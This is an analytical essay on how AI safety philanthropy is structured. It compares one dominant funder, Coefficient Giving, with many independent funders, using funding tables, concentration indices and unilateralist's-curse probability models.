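# One Dominant Funder or Many Independent Funders in AI Safety: Harmful Grants Against Shared Mistakes

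## The two dangers, and who funds AI safety now

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft and misuse, and the design of laws and institutions. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is by far the largest philanthropic funder.

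A field's funder structure is how many funders it has, how much money each controls, who makes their decisions, and whether they can block or correct one another. Designing one involves a trade-off between two dangers. If many funders can each pay for a project alone, a harmful project can go ahead when only the most optimistic of them approves it. When one funder supplies most of the money, its misjudgements affect the whole field, and few others can make up for them.

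### One project in two funding worlds

Suppose a small research group asks for $300,000 to develop and publish a method for training AI models to find and repair security flaws in software. Hospitals and power companies could use the method to fix their systems before anyone attacks them. But AI developers could also use it to make their next models more capable, and attackers could use the same skills against unrepaired systems. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab invites research on this tension and hypothesizes that some skills, such as detection, help defenders more, while others, such as evasion, help attackers more. A careful grantmaker could either approve or reject the application.

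Suppose ten grantmakers study the application separately and estimate its net effect, in units of $1 million worth of good. The true effect, which none of them can observe, is −2, so publication would do more harm than good. Competent people will still differ, and their estimates might be −5, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −2, −1, −1 and +3, which average exactly −2.

In a world with ten funders, each of these grantmakers works for a different one and can spend $300,000 without asking anyone else. Nine refuse, but the tenth pays, the group publishes, and the harm follows. Funding a project that does more harm than good is a wrong approval, or false positive. Philosophers call the pattern behind it the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often. In a world with a single large funder, only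 one grantmaker's judgment counts. If that grantmaker is chosen at random from the same ten, the harmful project goes ahead one time in ten.

If the true value is instead +2 and every estimate is reversed, nine grantmakers see a benefit and one sees a loss. With ten funders, the group finds its money. With one funder, there is a one in ten chance that the funder is the pessimist, and the group then has nowhere else to apply. Failing to fund a project that would have done enough good to justify its cost is a wrong rejection, or false negative. (A grant that does some good, but too little for its price, wastes money but is neither a harmful grant nor a wrong rejection.) On these invented numbers, the single funder does better. It gets each project wrong one time in ten, while the ten funders never miss the good project but always fund the harmful one. Its advantage is larger still because nobody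 can unpublish a method, while a rejected group can reapply a year later with a stronger case.

The single funder's position gets worse once it handles many applications. Suppose the pessimist's −3 came from a general belief that published security research always helps attackers more than defenders. That belief would lead the funder to reject the next forty security projects too. Such a mistake is a correlated error, meaning that several grant decisions share it because they depend on the same person, evidence, advice or outlook. Ten funders can also make a correlated error if they all rely on the same adviser.

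In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's staff described something similar in their own record. They wrote that they had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research. They were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a much smaller fund with several donors, had already been paying for some of that work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Part of the increase came about because better models had made experiments more practical, so not all of it reflects the earlier mistake. Still, one organisation's outlook had held back a whole branch of the field, and AISTOF could fill only some of the gap.

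A dominant funder is one so large that most of its grantees could not replace its money if it withdrew. Whether Coefficient is dominant depends on how much other funders have to give.

### Who gives how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, version of 1 November) lists thirteen funders' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, is one of the thirteen. The shares in the last column are calculated from the sum of the bulletin's rows.

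| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder and adviser, mainly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 | 5.4% |
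| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from more than a dozen donors | not listed | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant platform announced in July 2026, with several funders | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
| AISTOF | Fast-moving fund with several donors | 15 | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 1.1% |
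| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, a large-scale grantmaker since 2026 | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme backed by the investor Jan Beckers | not listed | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Open platform for donors and individual grantmakers | 6 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 566.2 | 1,852 | 100% |

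Coefficient is a dominant funder for organisations as large as Kairos, Epoch AI and Resolution. Kairos, which builds programmes to bring new people into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Replacing that $25 million a year would take more than half of what AISTOF expects to give in total in 2026. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a Coefficient renewal of $68 million over three years, or about $22.7 million a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $646,000 for Epoch in its 2026 main round, about one thirty-fifth of that annual amount. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Apart from Coefficient, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more than $160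 million in total in 2026.

By contrast, most funders in the table could pay for the $300,000 security project on their own, although several take no unsolicited applications. SFF also gives about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. In principle, about fifty separate decision-makers have enough money to fund the project. The field can therefore suffer from both dangers at once, because a small project may find its one enthusiast among dozens of possible backers, while an organisation with a budget of $25 million a year depends on one or two.

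### Measuring concentration

A funder's share of the total is the simplest measure of concentration. Coefficient's was 409/566.2, or 72%, in 2025, and will be 1,000/1,852, or 54%, in 2026 if the forecasts hold. The largest share leaves out how the rest of the money divides, however. The effective number of funders takes account of every share. If the shares are s₁, s₂, … sₙ, it is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

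Ten equal funders have shares of 0.1 each. The squares of those shares add up to 0.1, and N is 10. When the shares are unequal, N is the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

For 2025, Coefficient's share of 0.722 contributes 0.522 to the sum. Longview adds 0.011, SFF 0.004, Macroscopic 0.003 and the remaining funders about 0.001 combined. The sum is 0.541, so N is 1.85. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the other ten funders 0.008 combined. The sum is 0.330, so N rises to 3.03. Funding from the bulletin's thirteen organisations is therefore about as concentrated as if three funders gave equal amounts.

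Because the shares are squared, the largest funder strongly affects N, the effective number of funders. N cannot exceed one divided by the square of the largest share. With Coefficient at 54%, that limit is 3.43, however many small funders join. For N to reach five, the largest funder would have to hold less than 45% of the money.

Many of the 2026 figures are forecasts, and some are weakly supported. Manifund estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from $130 million of grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit and covers causes other than AI as well. Astralis had mobilised $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million.

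Coefficient's row has problems too. In *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), a job posting that has since closed, Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as covering AI and biosecurity together. Its September post supports the bulletin's figure, giving over $1 billion for AI work and counting more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately. But these are commitments, and some of them, like Epoch's, run for several years. The same post gives $351 million for 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public funds, one of which also supports work outside AI.

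The next table shows both measures under different assumptions. The cautious case for 2026 assumes $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $100 million from Longview, $60 million from Astralis and $50 million from Macroscopic.

| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as the bulletin lists it | 72% | 1.85 |
| 2025, with Coefficient at $351m | 69% | 2.00 |
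| 2025, with $20m added for Astralis | 70% | 1.98 |
| 2026, as the bulletin lists it | 54% | 3.03 |
| 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation at $130m | 58% | 2.76 |
| 2026, cautious figures for four funders | 65% | 2.28 |
| 2026, with Coefficient at $850m | 50% | 3.39 |

The $20 million for Astralis is a guess at a missing entry. The foundation had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025. Under every assumption, concentration falls from the first year to the second, and Coefficient still gives about half of the money or more.

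Some money also appears in two rows. Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now makes grants itself. AISTOF gave $2.77 million through Manifund between January and October 2026, well over a third of the money that passed through the platform. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic jointly run *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million. The SFF row includes money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI portion of that year's $34.33 million at about $29 million. None of these amounts is large enough to change the overall pattern. The rows also leave out many small funders and what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety.

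### Counting by source of money

Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had separate sources of money in 2025, but they have shared a donor since 2026, so counting them as two separate sources now overstates their independence. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists a single Funder for that round, Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as an SFF funder in 2026. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had already supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

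The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its 2026 main round. Tallinn funds $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz funds $29.03 million, or 46%. Moskovitz contributes to 70 of the round's 115 listed grants. He funds nearly all of some grants, including $896,000 of the $927,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Tallinn alone funds the other 45, including one to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

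Lightcone Commons also gets money from the same two men. Its launch announcement in July 2026 listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. The round has since grown to an expected $45 million, and the website no longer lists how much came from each man.

Suppose that all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million at SFF and $5 million at Lightcone Commons brings their share of the 2026 total to 56%. If Tallinn's two contributions are also combined, the effective number of funders falls from 3.03 to about 2.9. The change is small because Coefficient's size already determined most of the result. The overlap matters more to grantees looking for a second funder. An organisation that lost its Coefficient grant in 2025 could turn to SFF for money from a different fortune.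 In 2026, almost half of SFF's main round depends on the same fortune as Coefficient, so both would shrink if Moskovitz stopped giving.

The assumption that all of Coefficient's money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz is too strong, though. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Its total that year was a little over $1 billion, so other donors supplied about a fifth. That fraction covers all of Coefficient's causes, and the fraction for AI may differ. If it were the same for AI in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45% and the effective number of sources about four.

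These other donors protect grantees against the loss of one fortune, but much less against a shared misjudgement, because their money still follows Coefficient's advice. Moskovitz's money at SFF, by contrast, comes from the same fortune, but a separate panel of twelve part-time evaluators recommends the grants. Counting sources of money therefore helps to assess the risk that a funder withdraws, but assessing the risk of wrong judgements requires counting the people who decide.

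Coefficient has many such people. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in their first year. Five of the bulletin's thirteen funders expect to give less than that in 2026. So staff at a large funder can exercise a good deal of separate judgement, although they share a strategy and leadership.

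Smaller funders share some of their evaluators. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and are among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, advises the Schmidt Sciences programme on trustworthy AI.

Fortunes with different owners may still fall at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth riding on AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in one AI company. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss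 might matter less because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. Still, a grantee that kept three funders in case it lost one could lose money from all three in such a crash.

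## Estimating the chance that some funder backs a harmful project

The security project in the opening example was certain to find a backer because the example fixed all ten funders' estimates in advance and one was positive. Funders considering a real application do not know how the others will judge it, so they need to estimate the probability that at least one will approve it. Suppose each of ten funders independently has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the project is funded 65% of the time. If all of the roughly fifty people who could pay $300,000 on their own in 2026 considered it, the chance of funding would be 99.5% under the same assumptions.

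### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model of the problem. Each of N actors can carry out the same project alone, and all of them want only what is best for the world. None of them can see the project's value to the world, V. Each sees V plus a random error and acts if the total is above zero. The errors average zero, so no actor is biased towards acting.

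A harmful project has a negative V, and an actor approves it by mistake when the error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, the chance of this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V)

Each actor refuses with probability 1 − p. When the errors are independent, all N refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one approves is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and let one unit of value equal one standard deviation of error. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within one unit of the truth. If a project's true value is −1, a funder approves it if they overestimate its value by more than one unit, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves is 58% with five funders and 92.5% with fifteen.

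| Funders who can each pay | Chance that at least one approves, independent errors | The same, errors correlated at 0.5 | Minimum estimate each must demand to return to 16%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.12 |
| 15 | 92.5% | 61% | 1.28 |
| 50 | 99.98% | 78% | 1.70 |

The same problem arises in auctions. When many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Adding bidders makes the average guess more accurate, but it also pushes the highest guess further above the true value.

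The third column allows funders' errors to be correlated, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume throughout that they are independent. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each funder's error comes from something they all share, such as advice from the same expert. Sharing advisers makes it less likely that one funder will back a project the others reject. If the funders shared all of their error, the chance that at least one of fifty approves the project would be the same as the chance that a single funder does.

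The result also depends on how bad the project is. If value is measured in multiples of the typical error, the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs a project is 84% for a project worth −0.5, 11% for one worth −2, and less than 1% for one worth −3. Projects that are clearly terrible are therefore seldom funded. But a project that does ten times the damage is just as likely to find a backer if the errors are also ten times as large. Errors may well be large when the worry is a rare disaster. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that such events leave little data, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions.

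In the formula, N should be the number of funders who will consider the application and could pay for it, which is usually far smaller than the number in the field. An applicant who writes to five funders faces five decisions, and N rises each time they apply to another funder after a refusal.

### What funders can do about it

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that actors share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. An optimistic funder may then learn of a danger that only the others had noticed. But talking takes time, and funders may not know who else has the application. The evidence may be dangerous to spread, as with an unpublished method of attack. It may also be personal, because grantmakers often doubt the applicant more than the idea and hesitate to put that in writing for a large group. Funders can also still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

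A funder can also set a higher standard for funding a project, without contacting anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because winning suggests that they have overestimated it. Similarly, a funder's decision to pay changes the outcome only if everyone else refuses, so the funder should estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else has refused.

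*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses this reasoning for simple yes-or-no judgments. Suppose five funders are each right 75% of the time, and half of all projects are good. One funder judges a project good. Its decision matters only if the other four judged the project bad. Its favourable judgment cancels one of theirs, and each of the remaining three multiplies the odds of harm by three. The odds are then 27 to 1 that the project is harmful, so the lone supporter should give it less than a 4% chance of being good.

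If every funder follows this argument and refuses projects regardless of its own judgment, the refusals no longer carry any information, and a lone supporter has reason to fund the project after all. In the stable solution, each funder approves a random selection of the projects it likes. With fifteen funders who are each right 75% of the time, each should approve about 15% of the projects it likes. A harmful project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every funder simply follows its own judgment, but a good project goes unfunded 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same fifteen funders would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

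When funders have numerical estimates, they can require a higher estimate for approval instead of using random choice. To bring the chance that at least one of five funders approves a project worth −1 back to 16%, each must approve it with probability q, where (1 − q)⁵ = 0.84. This gives q = 3.4%. A funder's error exceeds +1.83 with that probability, so each funder should require an estimate of at least −1 + 1.83 = 0.83.

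The higher bar blocks fewer good projects than one might expect. A single funder with no extra bar approves a project worth +1 84% of the time. Five funders with a bar of 0.83 each approve it only 57% of the time, but at least one of them does so 98.5% of the time. So on these two projects, five cautious funders wrongly approve no more often than the single funder and wrongly reject far less often. They do worse on mildly harmful projects. At least one of the five approves a project worth −0.5 38% of the time, compared with 31% for the single funder.

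These results depend on every funder keeping to the bar. If one of the five goes back to approving anything with a positive estimate, the chance of funding the project worth −1 rises from 16% to 27%. Each funder also has to know roughly how many others could fund the project.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate an even higher bar: 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They assume that the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and choose the bar that produces the most value across all projects. The figure of 0.83 is meant only to match a single funder's error rate on one kind of harmful project.

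Their remaining remedy is a rule for the whole group, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Funders keep their own opinions but follow the rule when deciding whether to act. They use a deliberately silly example to show how little such a rule needs to do. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of a wrong approval returns to that of one actor, however large the group. But the group is still exposed to that person's mistakes, and few people would accept the rule.

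In more practical versions, actors follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and respect the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until guidelines were agreed at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. If no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority in favour.

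A vote limited to those who can pay may lean towards approval. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people never acquire the means to do something because they think it would be wrong. Someone who believes a line of research is dangerous is unlikely to set up a fund for it, and so is unlikely to have a vote.

All these remedies serve what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. Grantmakers who follow it can still believe that everyone else is wrong about an application, but they should treat being the only supporter of a risky project as a reason to hold back. The principle also applies to anyone with a veto, because the most pessimistic person decides when one person can block a project.

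### Which grants the curse applies to

The unilateralist's curse matters for a particular grant only if one funder's money is enough to start the project. If a project needs three funders, the most optimistic one cannot start it alone, and any of the three can stop it by declining. The harm must also fall on people other than the funder and the grantee, since people who would bear the loss themselves already have reason to be careful.

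The harm should also be hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues say that a milder form of the problem remains when an action is reversible, because undoing it takes resources and some damage may occur before anyone notices. Finally, no outside source should be ready to fund the project anyway. If an AI company would finance the same work next month, a funder's refusal only delays the harm by a month.

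Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company would soon publish an equivalent method even if no philanthropist paid for the project. Moving from one funder to five raises the chance that a philanthropist pays from 16% to 58%, or by 42 percentage points. But it raises the chance that the method comes out by only about 17 points, because philanthropic funding makes a difference only in the 40% of cases where no company would soon publish an equivalent.

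Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where society has no protection against a harmful decision after it is made. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. He names rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies as cases without such protection, and he thinks future AI belongs to all three.

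The table applies these tests to some common kinds of grant. The ratings are rough judgments about a typical case.

| Grant | Is one funder enough? | Does harm fall on others? | Is it hard to undo? | Is outside money scarce? | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method that also makes AI more capable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not, since AI companies pay for similar work | High if companies would not do it soon |
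| Drawing public attention to a little-known way of causing harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | High |
| A public campaign for a contested demand | Yes, if small | Yes, if it discredits later campaigns | Partly | Partly | Medium |
| Drafting a law | Yes | Yes | Partly, and legislators must agree first | Partly | Medium |
| A one-year stipend for a new researcher | Yes | Seldom | No | Usually | Low |
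| A research organisation that needs $25 million a year | Seldom | Possibly | Partly | Usually | Low |

The $300,000 security project meets the first three conditions but may not meet the fourth. Thinking Machines Lab, which invites such research, is an AI company, and other companies have commercial reasons to train models that repair software. If these companies would soon publish such a method anyway, ten philanthropists would prevent little harm by all refusing to fund the project.

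For the stipend, by contrast, a second and third funder mostly add chances to correct a wrong rejection. A funder that applied the principle of conformity to every application would turn away many newcomers to prevent harms their projects are very unlikely to cause.

### The dispute over spreading money out

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and took a large charitable funder with it. That month, Murphy (2022) posted *Proposal* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. *Proposal* suggests that donors consider how many sources of money a cause has, and gives an example target that no single source should supply more than 10% of a cause's funding. This would protect grantees against the loss of a funder and give people whom one funder had misjudged somewhere else to apply.

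A commenter objected with an example in which 100 funders do not coordinate, and any of them could pay for a project meant to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Ninety-nine think the project would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and funds it, so it goes ahead. The commenter had in mind projects such as publishing an analysis of the most promising ways to build highly capable AI, or campaigning for a certain regulation. Another participant asked why diversification would make this worse, since those funders could already take such risks. The commenter replied that the argument was against creating more funders who act alone.

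The model supports the objection. A limit of 10% per source requires at least ten funders. If each could fund a project alone and judged it independently, the chance that at least one would back a project worth −1 would be at least 82%, compared with 16% for a single funder.

But the example assumes that the 99 funders refused because they expected harm. In practice, funders usually refuse a project only because it looks worse than others competing for the same money. A hundredth funder who learns of 99 such refusals has good reason to doubt that the project is excellent, but much less reason to think it is dangerous.

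In a separate forum discussion about whether grantmaking was too centralised, some participants replied that the unilateralist's curse had to be weighed against the risk of wrongly rejecting good projects, and that nobody had shown which did more harm. One participant added that applicants with some connections could already take a risky idea to rich people outside the movement, especially if it concerned AI. If so, keeping one small group of grantmakers in charge would stop few harmful projects.

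Whether five funders do better than one depends on how many applications are harmful, how much damage those projects do, and whether the funders raise their standards. Suppose every application in the model is worth either +1 or −1, and a single funder backs 16% of the harmful projects and rejects 16% of the good ones. Between them, five funders who make no adjustment back 58% of the harmful projects and miss almost none of the good ones, so they do better overall as long as fewer than 27% of applications are harmful. If each harmful project does five times as much damage as a good one does good, and the chances of approval stay the same, that limit falls to about 7%. If each of the five backs only projects it estimates to be worth at least 0.83, they do better than the single funder whatever the mix of good and harmful applications.

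So the estimate depends heavily on how common harmful applications are, and the evidence on this is mostly opinion. One programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that a substantial fraction of rejected applications for work on the long-term future seemed likely to do harm, not just to be poor value. Critics replied that this argument had kept decisions in the hands of a few people whose own records were open to question. Both could be right, since harmful applications may be common and the people who identify them may also overuse the label.

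*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further in defending independent action. Its main argument is that people who want to act alone already face strong pressure not to, including loyalty to friends, the wish to conform, lawsuits and the loss of funding or promotion. On this view, another rule favouring deference would hold back useful projects in most fields.

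Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, perhaps because other pressures held people back too much. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

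This historical argument gives limited support to letting any funder back any project. Other pressures can offset the curse only where they exist, and it is hard to see what would restrain a private funder that spends its own money, needs no one else's approval and wants to find projects that others have missed. By contrast, a junior grantmaker at a large organisation who fears looking foolish may well need encouragement to disagree.

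Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, considers the unilateralist's curse a serious but manageable objection to creating more large funders. Lewars runs an advisory firm for major donors and acknowledges a conflict of interest. He expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, and argues that a handful of professional funders who compare notes are hardly acting unilaterally. He adds that a lone funder has no peer who could talk it out of a mistake.

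Having only fourteen funders does not help Lewars's case much. If they judge independently and never talk, the chance that at least one backs a project worth −1 is still 91%. His argument therefore depends on the funders comparing notes and acting on what they hear. He also writes that none of the remedies proposed by Bostrom and colleagues puts a single person in charge, but the rule that the tallest person decides does. Bostrom and colleagues rejected that rule partly because it offers no protection against that person's errors, which is also Lewars's complaint about a dominant funder.

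### Evidence from actual grants

The public record is sparse and contains no clear case of a funder backing an AI safety project that several others had refused because they feared it would do harm.

AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research projects, is fairly close to an example of one funder backing a project that others considered harmful. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed (*Closing the LTFF*), assessed the camp and was unenthusiastic about most of its research directions. Some people went further in public discussion, calling the camp's recent effect negative, though with little confidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later matched donations to the camp until the end of March 2026. But most of the stated doubts concerned the quality of the research, and SFF may simply have judged that quality differently.

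An evaluator from an earlier SFF round described several organisations that some evaluators wanted to fund and others considered harmful. Many of them got no money, partly because the evaluators took one another's objections seriously. The account does not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check who was right.

Grantmakers have good reasons for making so little public. They can stop reading an application once it is clearly below the bar, often long before they have a firm view on whether the project would do harm. Accusing a project of being harmful takes much more work than rejecting it, and may make an enemy or ruin an applicant who deserved better. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that harmful grants are rare.

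Funders could estimate p and P from their own past applications. Five grantmakers, ideally from different organisations, could each score the same hundred applications before discussing any of them. Among the applications with a negative average score, the share of individual scores above zero would give a rough estimate of p. The share of those applications with at least one positive score would estimate P without assuming that errors are independent. If 20 applications had negative averages and 9 of them had at least one positive score, P for five funders would be about 45%. Because this method treats the average score as the truth, it cannot detect a harmful project that all five like or a good one that they all dismiss.

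## Estimating the cost when a dominant funder is wrong

### What one wrong rejection costs

A funder that wrongly rejects a project spends the money on something else, so the loss is the difference between what the two would have achieved. The loss also shrinks if another funder may pay for the rejected project. A rough estimate is

Loss = c × (m − 1) × (1 − r)

Here c is the project's cost, m is the good it does per dollar relative to the weakest grant the funder makes instead, and r is the chance that someone else pays in time. The result is in dollars' worth of that weakest grant.

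Suppose a project costs $300,000, does three times as much good per dollar as the funder's weakest grant, and has a 50% chance of finding money elsewhere. Rejecting it loses 0.3 × 2 × 0.5, or $0.3 million. An organisation that needs $25 million a year has fewer alternatives. If it does as much good per dollar but has only a 10% chance of replacing the money, the loss is 25 × 2 × 0.9, or $45 million a year. That is 150 times the first loss, on a budget about 83 times as large.

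Coefficient Giving has published a figure that can be used as an estimate of m. It says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give. If $10 million of such opportunities went unfunded, the loss would be between $10 million and $40 million. Coefficient made this estimate while trying to attract donors, so it calls for some caution. Many of these opportunities also lack funding for reasons that have little to do with misjudgement. For example, some conservative policy groups would be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and a group that works on European policy benefits from visibly European donors. The multiple therefore measures the cost of relying on one source of money, whether or not its grantmakers have made a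 mistake.

Filling a funding gap late can be nearly as costly as never filling it. Coefficient's delayed increase in technical safety grants came to $111 million between 2024 and 2025. Suppose $50 million of that increase should have come a year earlier, and that each of those dollars would have done twice as much good as a dollar of the grants made instead. The smaller fund AISTOF gave $15 million in total in 2025. Even if it had put the same amount into these gaps a year earlier, $35 million would have remained unfunded. At a net loss of one dollar of value for each unfunded dollar, the delay would have cost $35 million.

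### How a mistake spreads beyond one grant

These estimates count only the applications a funder receives, but a dominant funder's preferences also affect what people apply for. One adviser to major donors has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. In the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz accepted a critic's account that his decisions had had a chilling effect, and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Rejection records omit projects that were never proposed, so a funder that studies only its own files will underestimate its influence. It could learn more by paying an outsider to ask grantees, in confidence, which projects they would start if the funding were anonymous.

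A dominant funder can also influence people who have not yet applied for grants, by funding their training. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some of these people later advise funders or become grantmakers. If the programmes leave out a line of work, fewer people will later propose it or be able to judge it. This effect is plausible, but nobody has published a study comparing these graduates' views with those of people who entered the field by other routes. MATS also has mentors from many organisations, which should weaken the effect.

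The same average loss can be spread across a field or concentrated in one part of it. Suppose a field has four branches with 25 good projects each, and its only funder wrongly rejects 16% of good projects. If each error is independent, the funder misses about 16 projects, spread across the branches. If the errors come from its view of each branch, it accepts or rejects all 25 projects in a branch together. It still misses 16 on average, but if it judges the branches independently, there is a 50% chance that at least one gets nothing. That may do much more damage, since people leave an unfunded branch and take their knowledge with them.

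A second funder would cut the chance from 50% to about 10% if it had an independent outlook and enough money to support any branch the first has rejected. If the two funders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall only to 23%.

### Counting independent judges

The same correlation determines how much a group gains from averaging its members' estimates. Suppose n judges are equally accurate. Each one's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). The variance of the average contains n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to

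Variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second part disappears but the first remains. More judges remove their individual mistakes and leave the shared one untouched.

If m independent judges averaged their estimates, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are only as accurate as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 are as accurate as 3/1.2, or 2.5, so the smaller group is more accurate. If a project's true value is positive and equal to one judge's typical error, the average estimate is wrongly negative 9% of the time for the ten judges and 6% for the three, compared with 16% for a single judge.

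| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
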